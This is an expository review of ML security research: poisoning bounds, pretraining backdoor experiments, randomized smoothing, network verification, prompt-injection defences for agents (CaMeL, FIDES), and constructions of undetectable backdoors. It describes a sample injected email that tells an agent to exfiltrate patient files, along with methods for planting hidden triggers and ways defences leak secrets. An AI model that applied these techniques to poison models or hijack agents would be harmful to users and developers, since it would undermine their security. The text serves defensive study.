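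*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if an accurate prediction requires n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. Partition voting with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of that limit. If the conjecture is true, refinements such as *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), which reuses each example in several models, can increase the number of poisoned examples tolerated by only a constant factor.

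### The 250-document attack on language models

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor at this stage. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

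With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training tokens, but this gave no protection. In smaller experiments on fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on selected examples of good behaviour, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

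To withstand 250 inserted documents, a partition vote needs a lead of more than 500 votes, and hence more than 500 separately trained models even if they all agree. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting these into 501 parts leaves about 520 million tokens for each model. At 20 tokens per parameter, the rule of thumb that Souly and colleagues followed, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original. All 501 weak models would also have to predict the same next token, although several are usually plausible in ordinary language. For pretraining, a certificate against this attack would therefore sacrifice most of what makes a large model useful.

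Voting is more practical for fine-tuning, which needs much less data. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split 50,000 examples of an assistant calling software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. The vote chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model without fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker who changed fewer than 249 examples could not make the assistant issue a different valid tool call. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, though running them in parallel would avoid the delay.

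These certificates do not cover pretraining. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could switch every vote at once.

Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish keeping an answer unchanged from preventing a particular harmful answer. Suppose that 100 models vote on the first word of some cleaning advice, with 40 votes for "Use", 35 for "Take", 20 for "Try" and 5 for "Mix". Three false examples can replace "Use" with "Take", which is harmless. Making "Mix" win takes at least 22, because it has to overtake both "Use" and "Take". The distinction matters because certificates for unchanged text cover only very short passages. With 20 models fine-tuned on human preferences, plain voting guaranteed that about six tokens on average would stay the same if one example was changed, and less than one token if nine were.

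Real attacks may be much weaker than the proof assumes. The proof assumes that a single false document can poison a whole model, but 100 documents were not enough to poison any of the models that Souly and colleagues trained. If each of 501 small models also took about 250 documents to poison, an attacker would need more than 60,000 to switch a majority. This figure is an extrapolation, since the smallest model in the study had 600 million parameters. Ghitu and Wicker found that voting helps far more than its certificates guarantee. When they manipulated a tenth of the preference data in one test, the attack's success rate fell from 49 per cent against a single model to 6 per cent against a vote of 20.

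Ordinary training can also weaken poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), false public comments in the pretraining data shifted a model's preference between two entities. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the shift, and models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15 per cent. These are test results, so they don't guarantee that fine-tuning will weaken poison in other cases.

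### Averaging over random noise

Voting can also protect against a patient who alters the scan. Here one model votes many times, each time on a copy of the scan with different random noise. Earlier researchers had proposed the idea with weaker guarantees. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved exactly how large a change the vote withstands.

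The method adds an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier gives whichever answer the model returns most often under this noise. Suppose that this answer is "refer" and that its probability is p, which is above one half. The attacker now shifts the scan by a distance r, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The proof finds the largest r at which "refer" must still win:

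1. The noisy copies of the original scan form a bell-shaped cloud, and those of the altered scan form an identical cloud whose centre is r away.
2. All that is known about the model is that it answers "refer" on a region containing a share p of the first cloud. The proof assumes the worst such region, which is the one that contains as little as possible of the second cloud.
3. The further a point lies in the direction of the shift, the more likely it is under the second cloud compared with the first. The worst region therefore ends at a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with "refer" on the side of the original scan.
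4. For the region to contain a share p of the first cloud, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from its centre. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.
5. "Refer" keeps its majority as long as the second centre has not reached the boundary. The prediction is therefore safe against every shift shorter than R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. An attacker could use up this distance by changing 100 pixel values by 16 levels out of 255. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a typical colour photograph in these tests, the same distance allows a change of less than half a level per value, and the noise added for protection is about 300 times as large.

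The formula cannot be improved without more information about the model, because for any shift longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a model with the same p whose smoothed answer changes. Adding more noise increases σ but usually lowers p. In their lecture notes *Backdoors in ML*, Vafa, Alam and Saalmann (2026) explain that smoothing changes nothing when σ = 0 and gives every input the same answer when σ is enormous. They also present smoothing as a partial cure for backdoors.

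Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the hospital would have to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a cautious estimate of p, which left at most a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per photograph on a graphics card of the time. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. The theorem behind smoothing is proved, and sampling adds only a failure probability that the user can choose, so Szyller understates the guarantee by classing smoothing as an empirical defence.

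The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at radius 0.5, 37 per cent at radius 1 and 12 per cent at radius 3. Most of the progress since then has come from removing the noise before classification. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes adding noise, cleaning the image with a diffusion model (the type of network behind many image generators), and giving the result to an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because it holds for any model, including a diffusion model followed by a classifier.

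*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reached 71 per cent certified accuracy at radius 0.5 using only existing networks. Its classifier, which *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reused, is right on 88.6 per cent of unaltered photographs, so accuracy is about 18 percentage points lower even at this small radius. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traced part of the loss to errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise, and set new records on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by training the classifier to cope with those errors.

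### Proving facts about the network itself

Smoothing certifies a new classifier built around a network. Neural-network verification proves statements about the original network, without noise and without a failure probability.

A very small network shows how an exact method can prove a prediction that a quick bound cannot. Its input x lies between −1 and 1. Two neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the network subtracts both from 1.5 and refers the patient if the result is positive. Each neuron can reach 1, so a quick bound puts the lowest possible score at 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to guarantee a referral. An exact method splits the problem into two cases. If x ≥ 0, the second neuron outputs 0, and if x < 0, the first one does. The score is at least 0.5 in both cases, so every possible input leads to a referral.

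Each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so a network with n such neurons can require checking 2ⁿ cases. The leading programs compute quick bounds for a whole region and split it only where those bounds are too loose. They can also prove statements about whole ranges of inputs, not just inputs near one image. A long-standing benchmark has ten safety properties for 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with five inputs and 300 neurons.

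As of 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 neuron outputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems that verifiers now attempt. The largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 18 of the problems involve it, and some of those let the attacker alter just one pixel. The competition also includes two image classifiers that use the transformer, the architecture behind language models, but each has fewer than 80,000 parameters. They classify about 60 per cent of small photographs correctly, and the task is to prove that changing each pixel value by one level out of 255 cannot alter the answer.

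A verifier is a program, so it can contain mistakes. The competition therefore awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and it includes problems with hidden counterexamples to expose false proofs. The runner-up in 2026 was a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with an AI coding tool.

### Why small distances suit images better than text

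Changing a pixel slightly leaves a scan looking the same, so a good classifier should give the same answer. With text, the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed. Deleting "not" from "do not take with alcohol" reverses the advice, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. A certificate for small edits would require the model to give the same answer in the first case, where it should change, and would not cover the second. Attackers also don't need to keep their edits small. Szyller gives the example of a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request but answers it when the user adds a string of gibberish.

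One way around this is to measure distance between meanings. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings usually get similar lists. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe takes a sentence, such as a request for medical advice, and generates variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing. It then draws the smallest box around their embeddings, which have 30 numbers each. The verifier must prove that a classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

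Such a proof covers the box, but an attacker's next paraphrase may fall outside it, and a sentence with a different meaning may fall inside. The proof also does not cover the embedding model, which is far larger than the roughly 4,000-parameter classifier. For a chatbot that writes whole answers, requiring the same reply is the wrong goal, because many different replies may be equally good.

### Declining to answer

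Even for images, some dangerous inputs are far from anything in the training data. Lung scans from before 2019 include no cases of COVID-19, and spammers disguise forbidden pictures with large, conspicuous coloured rectangles. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows test inputs of any kind and lets the classifier abstain on some of them.

A classifier that judges each input separately cannot succeed here. Once an attacker finds a single scan that the model gets wrong, it can submit thousands of near-copies, none of which looks unusual on its own. The learner therefore collects a whole batch of test inputs, without their correct answers, before deciding which to reject. Its algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

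1. Train a rule h on the labelled data in the usual way.
2. Search for another rule in the same class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the batch, not counting inputs already rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two rules disagree, and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, answer the remaining inputs with h.

The proof assumes that the class contains a perfectly correct rule. That rule agrees with h on all the training data. If h were wrong on remaining inputs that made up more than a fraction ε of the batch, step 2 could have picked the correct rule, and the algorithm would not have stopped. So at most a fraction ε of the batch gets a wrong answer. Rejectron never rejects a training example. Honest test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, so with enough data it rejects few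 of them.

For the threshold rule for the blood marker, with 100,000 labelled records and a batch of 100,000 patients, there is a 95 per cent probability that the algorithm gives wrong answers for at most 1.9 per cent of the batch and rejects at most 1.9 per cent of honest inputs. This holds even if the attacker sees h and has unlimited computing power. For a class with a VC dimension of 25, both bounds rise to about 9.4 per cent. The bounds shrink only with the square root of the amount of data, so making them ten times smaller takes roughly a hundred times as many records and patients. Goldwasser and her co-authors proved that for some classes no algorithm can do substantially better.

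This is a weaker guarantee for each patient than a certificate. In a batch of 100,000, an error rate of 1.9 per cent means 1,900 patients get wrong predictions, and the attacker may choose which ones. The method is better at stopping mass attacks, such as spam, than an attack on one person. It also depends heavily on the assumption that a perfect rule exists. If the best rule is wrong on 2 per cent of cases, no algorithm can guarantee that both the errors and the rejections of honest inputs stay below 5 per cent.

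In an experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues found one misclassified example of each of eight letters and added 3,000 barely altered copies of each example to the test data. SelectiveNet, a leading classifier that can abstain but judges each input separately, had an error rate of 77 per cent. A simplified variant of Rejectron, which trains a second model to tell test inputs from training inputs, had a low error rate and rejected few of the original test letters.

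The search in step 2 can be computationally infeasible even for halfspaces. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) makes the task easier by letting the learner reject the whole batch if it fails a statistical test. The test must accept a batch whose inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, and whenever it accepts, the classifier's error on the batch is low. This gives efficient algorithms for halfspaces and decision trees, but even a slight, harmless shift could make the learner reject the whole batch. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) avoids this for moderate shifts and also gives efficient algorithms that reject individual inputs. These results require training inputs from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian.

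## Agents that read malicious content

An *agent* is a language model that can use tools, such as searching an inbox, opening files or sending email. The model requests a tool call, a program carries it out and adds the result to the conversation, and the model decides what to do next. Suppose a clerk at the hospital asks an agent to send a patient's scan report to Dr Bell, at the address in her latest email. The agent searches the inbox for her name and finds, among the results, a message in which an attacker tells the agent to send all of Dr Bell's patient files to a new address and then delete the message. If the model obeys, this is a *prompt injection*, an attack in which an agent follows instructions in text that it should only read.

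In the usual adversary model, the attacker can write any text that the agent may read, but does not control the user's request, the descriptions of the tools or the program that runs them.

### Why the guarantee moves out of the model

The clerk's request and the emails reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to ignore instructions in the emails, or use *spotlighting*, where they mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, cites work in which adaptive attackers got past twelve recent defences, including spotlighting, although the reported attack success rates for most of them had been near zero. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why: if a model separates instructions from data only with some probability, an attacker can run an optimiser until it finds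 a text that gets through. Certificates that cover only small changes to the input don't help, because the attacker can write an entire email.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that the problem lies in the architecture. A language model turns the word "send" into the same list of numbers whether the clerk or the attacker wrote it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible test for telling them apart from the model's internal numbers is wrong with probability (1 − a)/2, where a is the test's advantage. It is therefore never wrong only if the two kinds of text never produce the same numbers. Single words clearly do produce the same numbers, but for the deeper layers, where the model has taken the context into account, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without proving it.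 Their theorem therefore helps explain why nobody has a certificate, but does not prove that none can exist. It also does not apply to systems in which a separate program controls what the agent may do.

Provable defences put their guarantee in that program. Dongol assumes the attacker controls the model, choosing which texts it treats as instructions and when it obeys them. Spotlighting fails with such a model, however it marks the text, because the model can ignore the marks. A defence that works under this assumption does not depend on how well the model was trained.

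### One request through CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known defence of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's earlier idea of using two language models, one that plans and one that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. The planning model sees the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the emails, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. In simplified form, the program for Dr Bell's report would be:

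```
emails  = search_inbox("Dr Bell")
address = ask_reader("Find Dr Bell's address", emails, EmailAddress)
report  = open_file("scan report 4417")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the emails and stores them in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
2. It passes them to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return a value of the requested type, here an email address.
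3. It labels every value with its *sources*, which record where the value came from, and its *readers*, the people who may see it. A value computed from others inherits their labels, so the address counts as untrusted, like the emails.
4. Before each tool call, it runs a *policy*, a small function that looks at the tool, the arguments and their labels and either allows or denies the call.

Even if the attacker's email completely fools the reading model, the model cannot add lines to the program, which has none that delete messages or open other patients' files. The model can still return the attacker's address in place of Dr Bell's. The policy then has to block the last line, which sends the report, for example by requiring that every recipient of a file be allowed to read it. The attacker is not allowed to read the report, so the interpreter refuses to send it.

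If Dr Bell really has a new address that is missing from the list of readers, the same policy blocks the legitimate request. A stricter policy, which requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, always blocks this program. Nikolaou and colleagues show this with a nearly identical program that takes a colleague's address from chat messages. Their tool, CaMeLoT, avoids wasted tool calls by checking the program against such rules before it runs. If the program fails the check, CaMeLoT has the planning model repair it. The tool cannot check facts that become available only during the run, such as who may read a particular file.

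The clerk could also approve the email by hand. Dongol proves that if the clerk approves one use of the email tool, an injected call can use up that approval and send private data before the planned email goes out. The proof also shows that if the clerk approves the exact recipient and content, only that email can be sent. However, people who have to approve many actions may stop reading them.

### FIDES and decisions made along the way

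*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, whose planning model chooses one tool call at a time and so does not need a complete program in advance. Labels determine what the model may see. Both systems use *information-flow control*, an older technique that attaches labels to data and combines them whenever the data are combined. For example, if Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either document is untrusted.

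The conversation with the planning model has a label too. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model process it. If the planning model reads the variable's contents, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and a policy can then forbid any action with serious consequences. A second policy lets the agent send data only if every recipient is authorised to read them.

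If the clerk asks the agent to read three emails and book an appointment if one requests it, the planning model must learn something about the emails to choose its next step. FIDES can restrict the isolated model to answering "yes" or "no" and show the planning model that answer. An attacker can falsify the answer, but one bit is too little to carry a new instruction, so the policy may accept it. A second query then extracts the date and time into a variable that the planning model never reads.

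### What the theorems cover

CaMeL's main guarantee is *control-flow integrity*. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as confining the agent to a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. If the plan contains the line "if the email is urgent, call the ward", an attacker can decide whether the call happens, but cannot add a call to somebody else. The guarantee holds because the plan exists before any model reads the emails.

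Keeping secrets from outsiders is a separate property. Its strongest common form is *noninterference*, which means that what an outsider sees does not depend on the secrets. CaMeL has no proof of this, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that it can fail. Suppose a program sets a flag to "positive", changes it to "negative" if a patient's secret test was negative, and emails an outsider if the flag still reads "positive". If the patient's test was positive, the line that changes the flag never runs, so CaMeL never labels the flag as secret and the email goes out, revealing the result. An attacker who cannot influence the plan can exploit this only if the planning model happens to write such code, but the example rules out a proof that CaMeL guarantees noninterference for every program.

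Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property for label tracking, called *explicit secrecy*. It requires that any fixed sequence of steps, carried out on two sets of stored data that differ only in their secrets, leave the public data identical. Emailing the diagnosis violates this, but emailing "please call us" does not, even if the agent does so only for patients with cancer, because the text is the same for all of them. An outsider who knows the rule still learns the diagnosis from the arrival of the email. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would essentially stop an agent from sending anything public after reading anything secret.

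Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for agents that write and run their own code. Changing the secrets does not change the probabilities of the outputs an outsider is allowed to see, although the outsider may still learn something from whether the program finishes. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem, and the agent runs on the same interpreter that was verified. A planner can still use an explicit command to declare a particular untrusted value trustworthy, which weakens the protection against untrusted data but not the protection of secrets.

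Noninterference also forbids leaks that the user wants, such as a calendar assistant telling anyone who asks when its owner is free. Dongol therefore compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and policies but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an injection lets the attacker learn only what they could also have learned from the imaginary one. A machine-checked theorem shows that this holds for every plan if, on first reading untrusted text, the agent permanently loses every tool that an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that when the model obeys does not depend on secrets. It also does not cover leaks through the timing or number of messages. Under this rule, the hospital's agent would lose its email tool when it opened the inbox, and Dr Bell would never get the report. The theorem does not rule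 out this failure, because it only compares the agent with an imaginary one that fails too.

### Design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) follow the same principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models probably cannot offer reliable guarantees, and recommend narrower agents that follow one or more of six patterns.

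| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get a malicious file counted as an invoice |
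| Two models | The model with tools handles untrusted text only through variables | Change the values of the variables |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

### Task success on AgentDojo

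Researchers usually measure these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a bank, a travel agency and the messaging service Slack. Its attacks place instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. The table combines results from Costa and colleagues, averaged over the four settings, with banking results from Garby and colleagues, whose own agent is called Randori. Task success is measured in runs without an attack.

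| Agent and model | Tasks | Success without policies | Success with policies | Successful attacks, without and with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | all | 84% | 42% | 152 and 0 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | all | 61% | 50% | 21 and 0 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | banking | 67% | 38% | 1 of 240 and 0 of 231 |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | banking | not tested | 75% | with policies, 2 of 432 |

Policies stopped every attack even on the ordinary agent, but they halved the number of tasks it completed. FIDES completes more tasks under the same policies, and its lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with the stronger model o1. CaMeL's fixed plan stops most of the banking attacks without any policy, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that the plan would not normally contain. Nikolaou and colleagues found that CaMeL with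 policies completed 49 of the full set of 97 tasks using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. At least 22 of the failures came from plans that did not do what the user wanted.

Newer models resist AgentDojo's attacks better. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each of five models in a version of the benchmark where several agents share the work. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, so researchers can no longer use AgentDojo to test whether a defence makes GPT-5.5 safer. However, these attacks are fixed in advance, and in a large test that Peters-Gill and colleagues cite, attackers who adapted beat every frontier model.

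Better models also lose less performance under the defence. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

### Attacks that stay within the rules

Labels record where a text came from, not whether it is true. If the clerk asks for a summary of the inbox, an attacker's email can make the summary false or empty without changing any action the agent takes. Both successful attacks on Randori were of this kind. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Blocking the attack would have meant refusing to make payments based on any untrusted file. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and placed it outside their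 threat model.

The guarantees also require correct labels and policies, which people can get wrong. Labels can disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the applicant database ended up in the summary. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the message as a trusted request and also emailed the data to an outsider. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. In the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate from 0.2 per cent to zero.

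An outsider may also learn secrets from the timing of messages or from refusals. CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that its labels do not cover. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and Garby and colleagues say that repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret one bit at a time. Secrets can leak even when exact messages are approved. In Dongol's example, an injected call tries to send a private value and succeeds only if that value equals the approved reply. If the two match, the reply goes out one step early, so an attacker who can time messages can infer the match.

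Tasks are hardest when the right action depends on the text's content. Costa and colleagues count 5 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks and 44 per cent of its banking tasks as this kind. When a user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. Although the plan was fixed, it allowed almost any action, and an attack succeeded when CaMeL ran without policies.

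Agents that operate a computer through its screen face this problem constantly because they must look at the screen to decide what to do next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes *branch steering*, in which an attacker alters what the agent sees so that it takes a harmful branch already in its plan. Policies are hard to write for these agents because a click at a given point on the screen could confirm a payment or close a window. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, which limits the branches and the details of each action and enforces these limits on the agent's network requests. COBRA needs approved descriptions of the services the agent uses, and it can't control what a permitted request does.

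## Backdoors that no test can detect

The defences for agents can work even if an attacker controls the model, because a separate program limits what the model can do. The hospital's classifier has no tools to limit, and a malicious contractor can use a backdoor to choose its answer. Whether the hospital could find the backdoor depends on the kind of model and how much of it the hospital can see.

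Goldwasser and colleagues consider a malicious trainer with two procedures. The first produces a classifier and a secret key. The second uses the key to slightly change any input so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers from the first procedure are computationally indistinguishable from honestly trained ones. They must therefore be about as accurate on ordinary inputs, since otherwise a user could tell them apart by counting mistakes.

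### A hidden signature check

If the hospital has only black-box access, the contractor can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The proof uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many other messages.

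The backdoored classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the attacker wants; otherwise it gives the original model's answer. An ordinary scan has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so the two models agree on every scan that the hospital is likely to test. Anyone who found an input on which they differ would have forged a signature. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is enough to guarantee that signature schemes exist.

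The hospital could not find a trigger by reading the model file, because the file contains only the public key. But it would see that the model checks signatures, which no honestly trained classifier needs to do. This backdoor is therefore undetectable only to someone with black-box access.

The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, which means that seeing altered inputs does not help anyone produce new ones. Suppose the contractor sells altered scans to patients who want a referral. A buyer who compares an altered scan with the original learns only one signature, which is useless for any other scan, so the contractor can keep charging for each one.

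The hospital might try to remove the backdoor by training the model a little further on its own data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail. They convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every measure of error, so gradient descent never changes its weights. The hospital would probably notice that further training had no effect, but the model would still have the backdoor.

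### Tampering only with the random numbers

The known results for white-box access cover far fewer kinds of model. Goldwasser and colleagues' main example is learning with random Fourier features. Each neuron in the first layer computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. The trainer draws these weights from a Gaussian distribution and fits only the last layer, which classifies the input by the sign of a weighted sum of the cosines.

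A malicious trainer draws the first-layer weights from a distribution that resembles a Gaussian, except that along one secret direction the weights fall into thin, evenly spaced layers. Moving a scan by the right amount in that direction shifts every cosine by about half a period. This reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of their total, which reverses the answer.

Detecting such layers without knowing the direction is a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. It is at least as hard as finding unusually short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. A second construction uses neurons that output max(0, x), known as ReLUs, and hides a direction of slightly higher variance that involves only a few of the inputs. Detecting it is a case of sparse principal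 component analysis (sparse PCA). Theorists believe this is hard because an efficient method would also find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. The guarantee for ReLUs is somewhat weaker. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) notes that a test's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows but need not be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

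In both cases, the trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. The hospital could therefore receive a backdoored model even if the contractor proved that it ran the right program on the right records, unless the proof also covered the source of randomness.

These backdoors are replicable because the attacker adds the same key to every scan. A buyer who subtracts an original scan from its altered version obtains the key and can use it to alter any other scan.

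### Robust models with an adversarial example at every input

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model err. Suppose a training algorithm always produced robust classifiers, meaning ones with no adversarial examples. If that algorithm had an undetectable backdoor, a malicious trainer could deliver a classifier in which every correctly classified input had an adversarial example nearby, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one. This argument applies to any robust training method, including future ones.

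Undetectable backdoors also limit what programs that verify robustness can achieve. A fast program that approved every classifier from the robust algorithm and never approved a fragile one would distinguish honest classifiers from backdoored ones, which is impossible if the backdoor is undetectable. Any correct verifier must therefore sometimes take infeasibly long or fail to approve a robust model. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem because it certifies a new classifier instead of the suspect one.

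With black-box access, the signature construction provides the backdoor that this argument needs for every training algorithm. The cosine networks are a poor example for white-box access, because they are not robust even without a backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in the backdoored networks than the key provides. No efficient test can distinguish these networks from honest ones, so the same attack must work on the honest ones too.

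*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general white-box result. It relies on *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a method of scrambling programs so that, if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell which one a scrambled version came from. Goldwasser and colleagues had considered obfuscation but thought its guarantee too weak to hide a backdoor from someone who can see the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues instead compare the backdoored model with an obfuscated honest one, assuming that honest developers also obfuscate their models before release to protect trade secrets and private training data. Under that assumption, a malicious developer can add a backdoor after any training procedure, including a robust one, and the backdoor is both undetectable with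 white-box access and non-replicable.

The drawback is that the honest model is very artificial. The developer converts the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. Obfuscation of this kind exists under well-studied assumptions, but it is far too slow for practical use. Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the idea to language models. Words have no last digits for an attacker to alter, so this version assumes a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

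### Backdoors that unlimited computing power cannot find

Bogdanov and colleagues removed the computational limit on the examiner. Their result covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer compresses n input values into a much smaller number m, using Gaussian random weights that training never changes.
- The later layers neither shrink nor stretch distances by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness levels of pixels.

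A puzzle illustrates the idea. Given 40 random numbers, the goal is to put a plus or minus sign in front of each so that the total is as close to zero as possible. There are about a trillion ways to choose the signs, so some choice almost certainly brings the total within a billionth of zero. With many hundreds of numbers, even better choices exist, but no known method can feasibly find them. The puzzle is easy to set up backwards, however, by choosing the signs first and then drawing random numbers that balance under those signs.

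The malicious trainer does this for the first layer. The secret key is a list of n signs that almost balances the weights of all m neurons at once. If the trainer adds 1 to each pixel with a plus sign and subtracts 1 from each pixel with a minus sign, every pixel changes, but the first layer's output hardly changes, and so the network's output hardly changes either. If certain lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can feasibly find any two different inputs that the network maps so close together.

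An examiner with unlimited computing power could find the key by trying every list of signs. Finding it would not prove that the trainer planted a backdoor, because honestly chosen random weights almost always have such a list too. The trainer knows a key that others cannot feasibly compute, but has added nothing unusual to the network.

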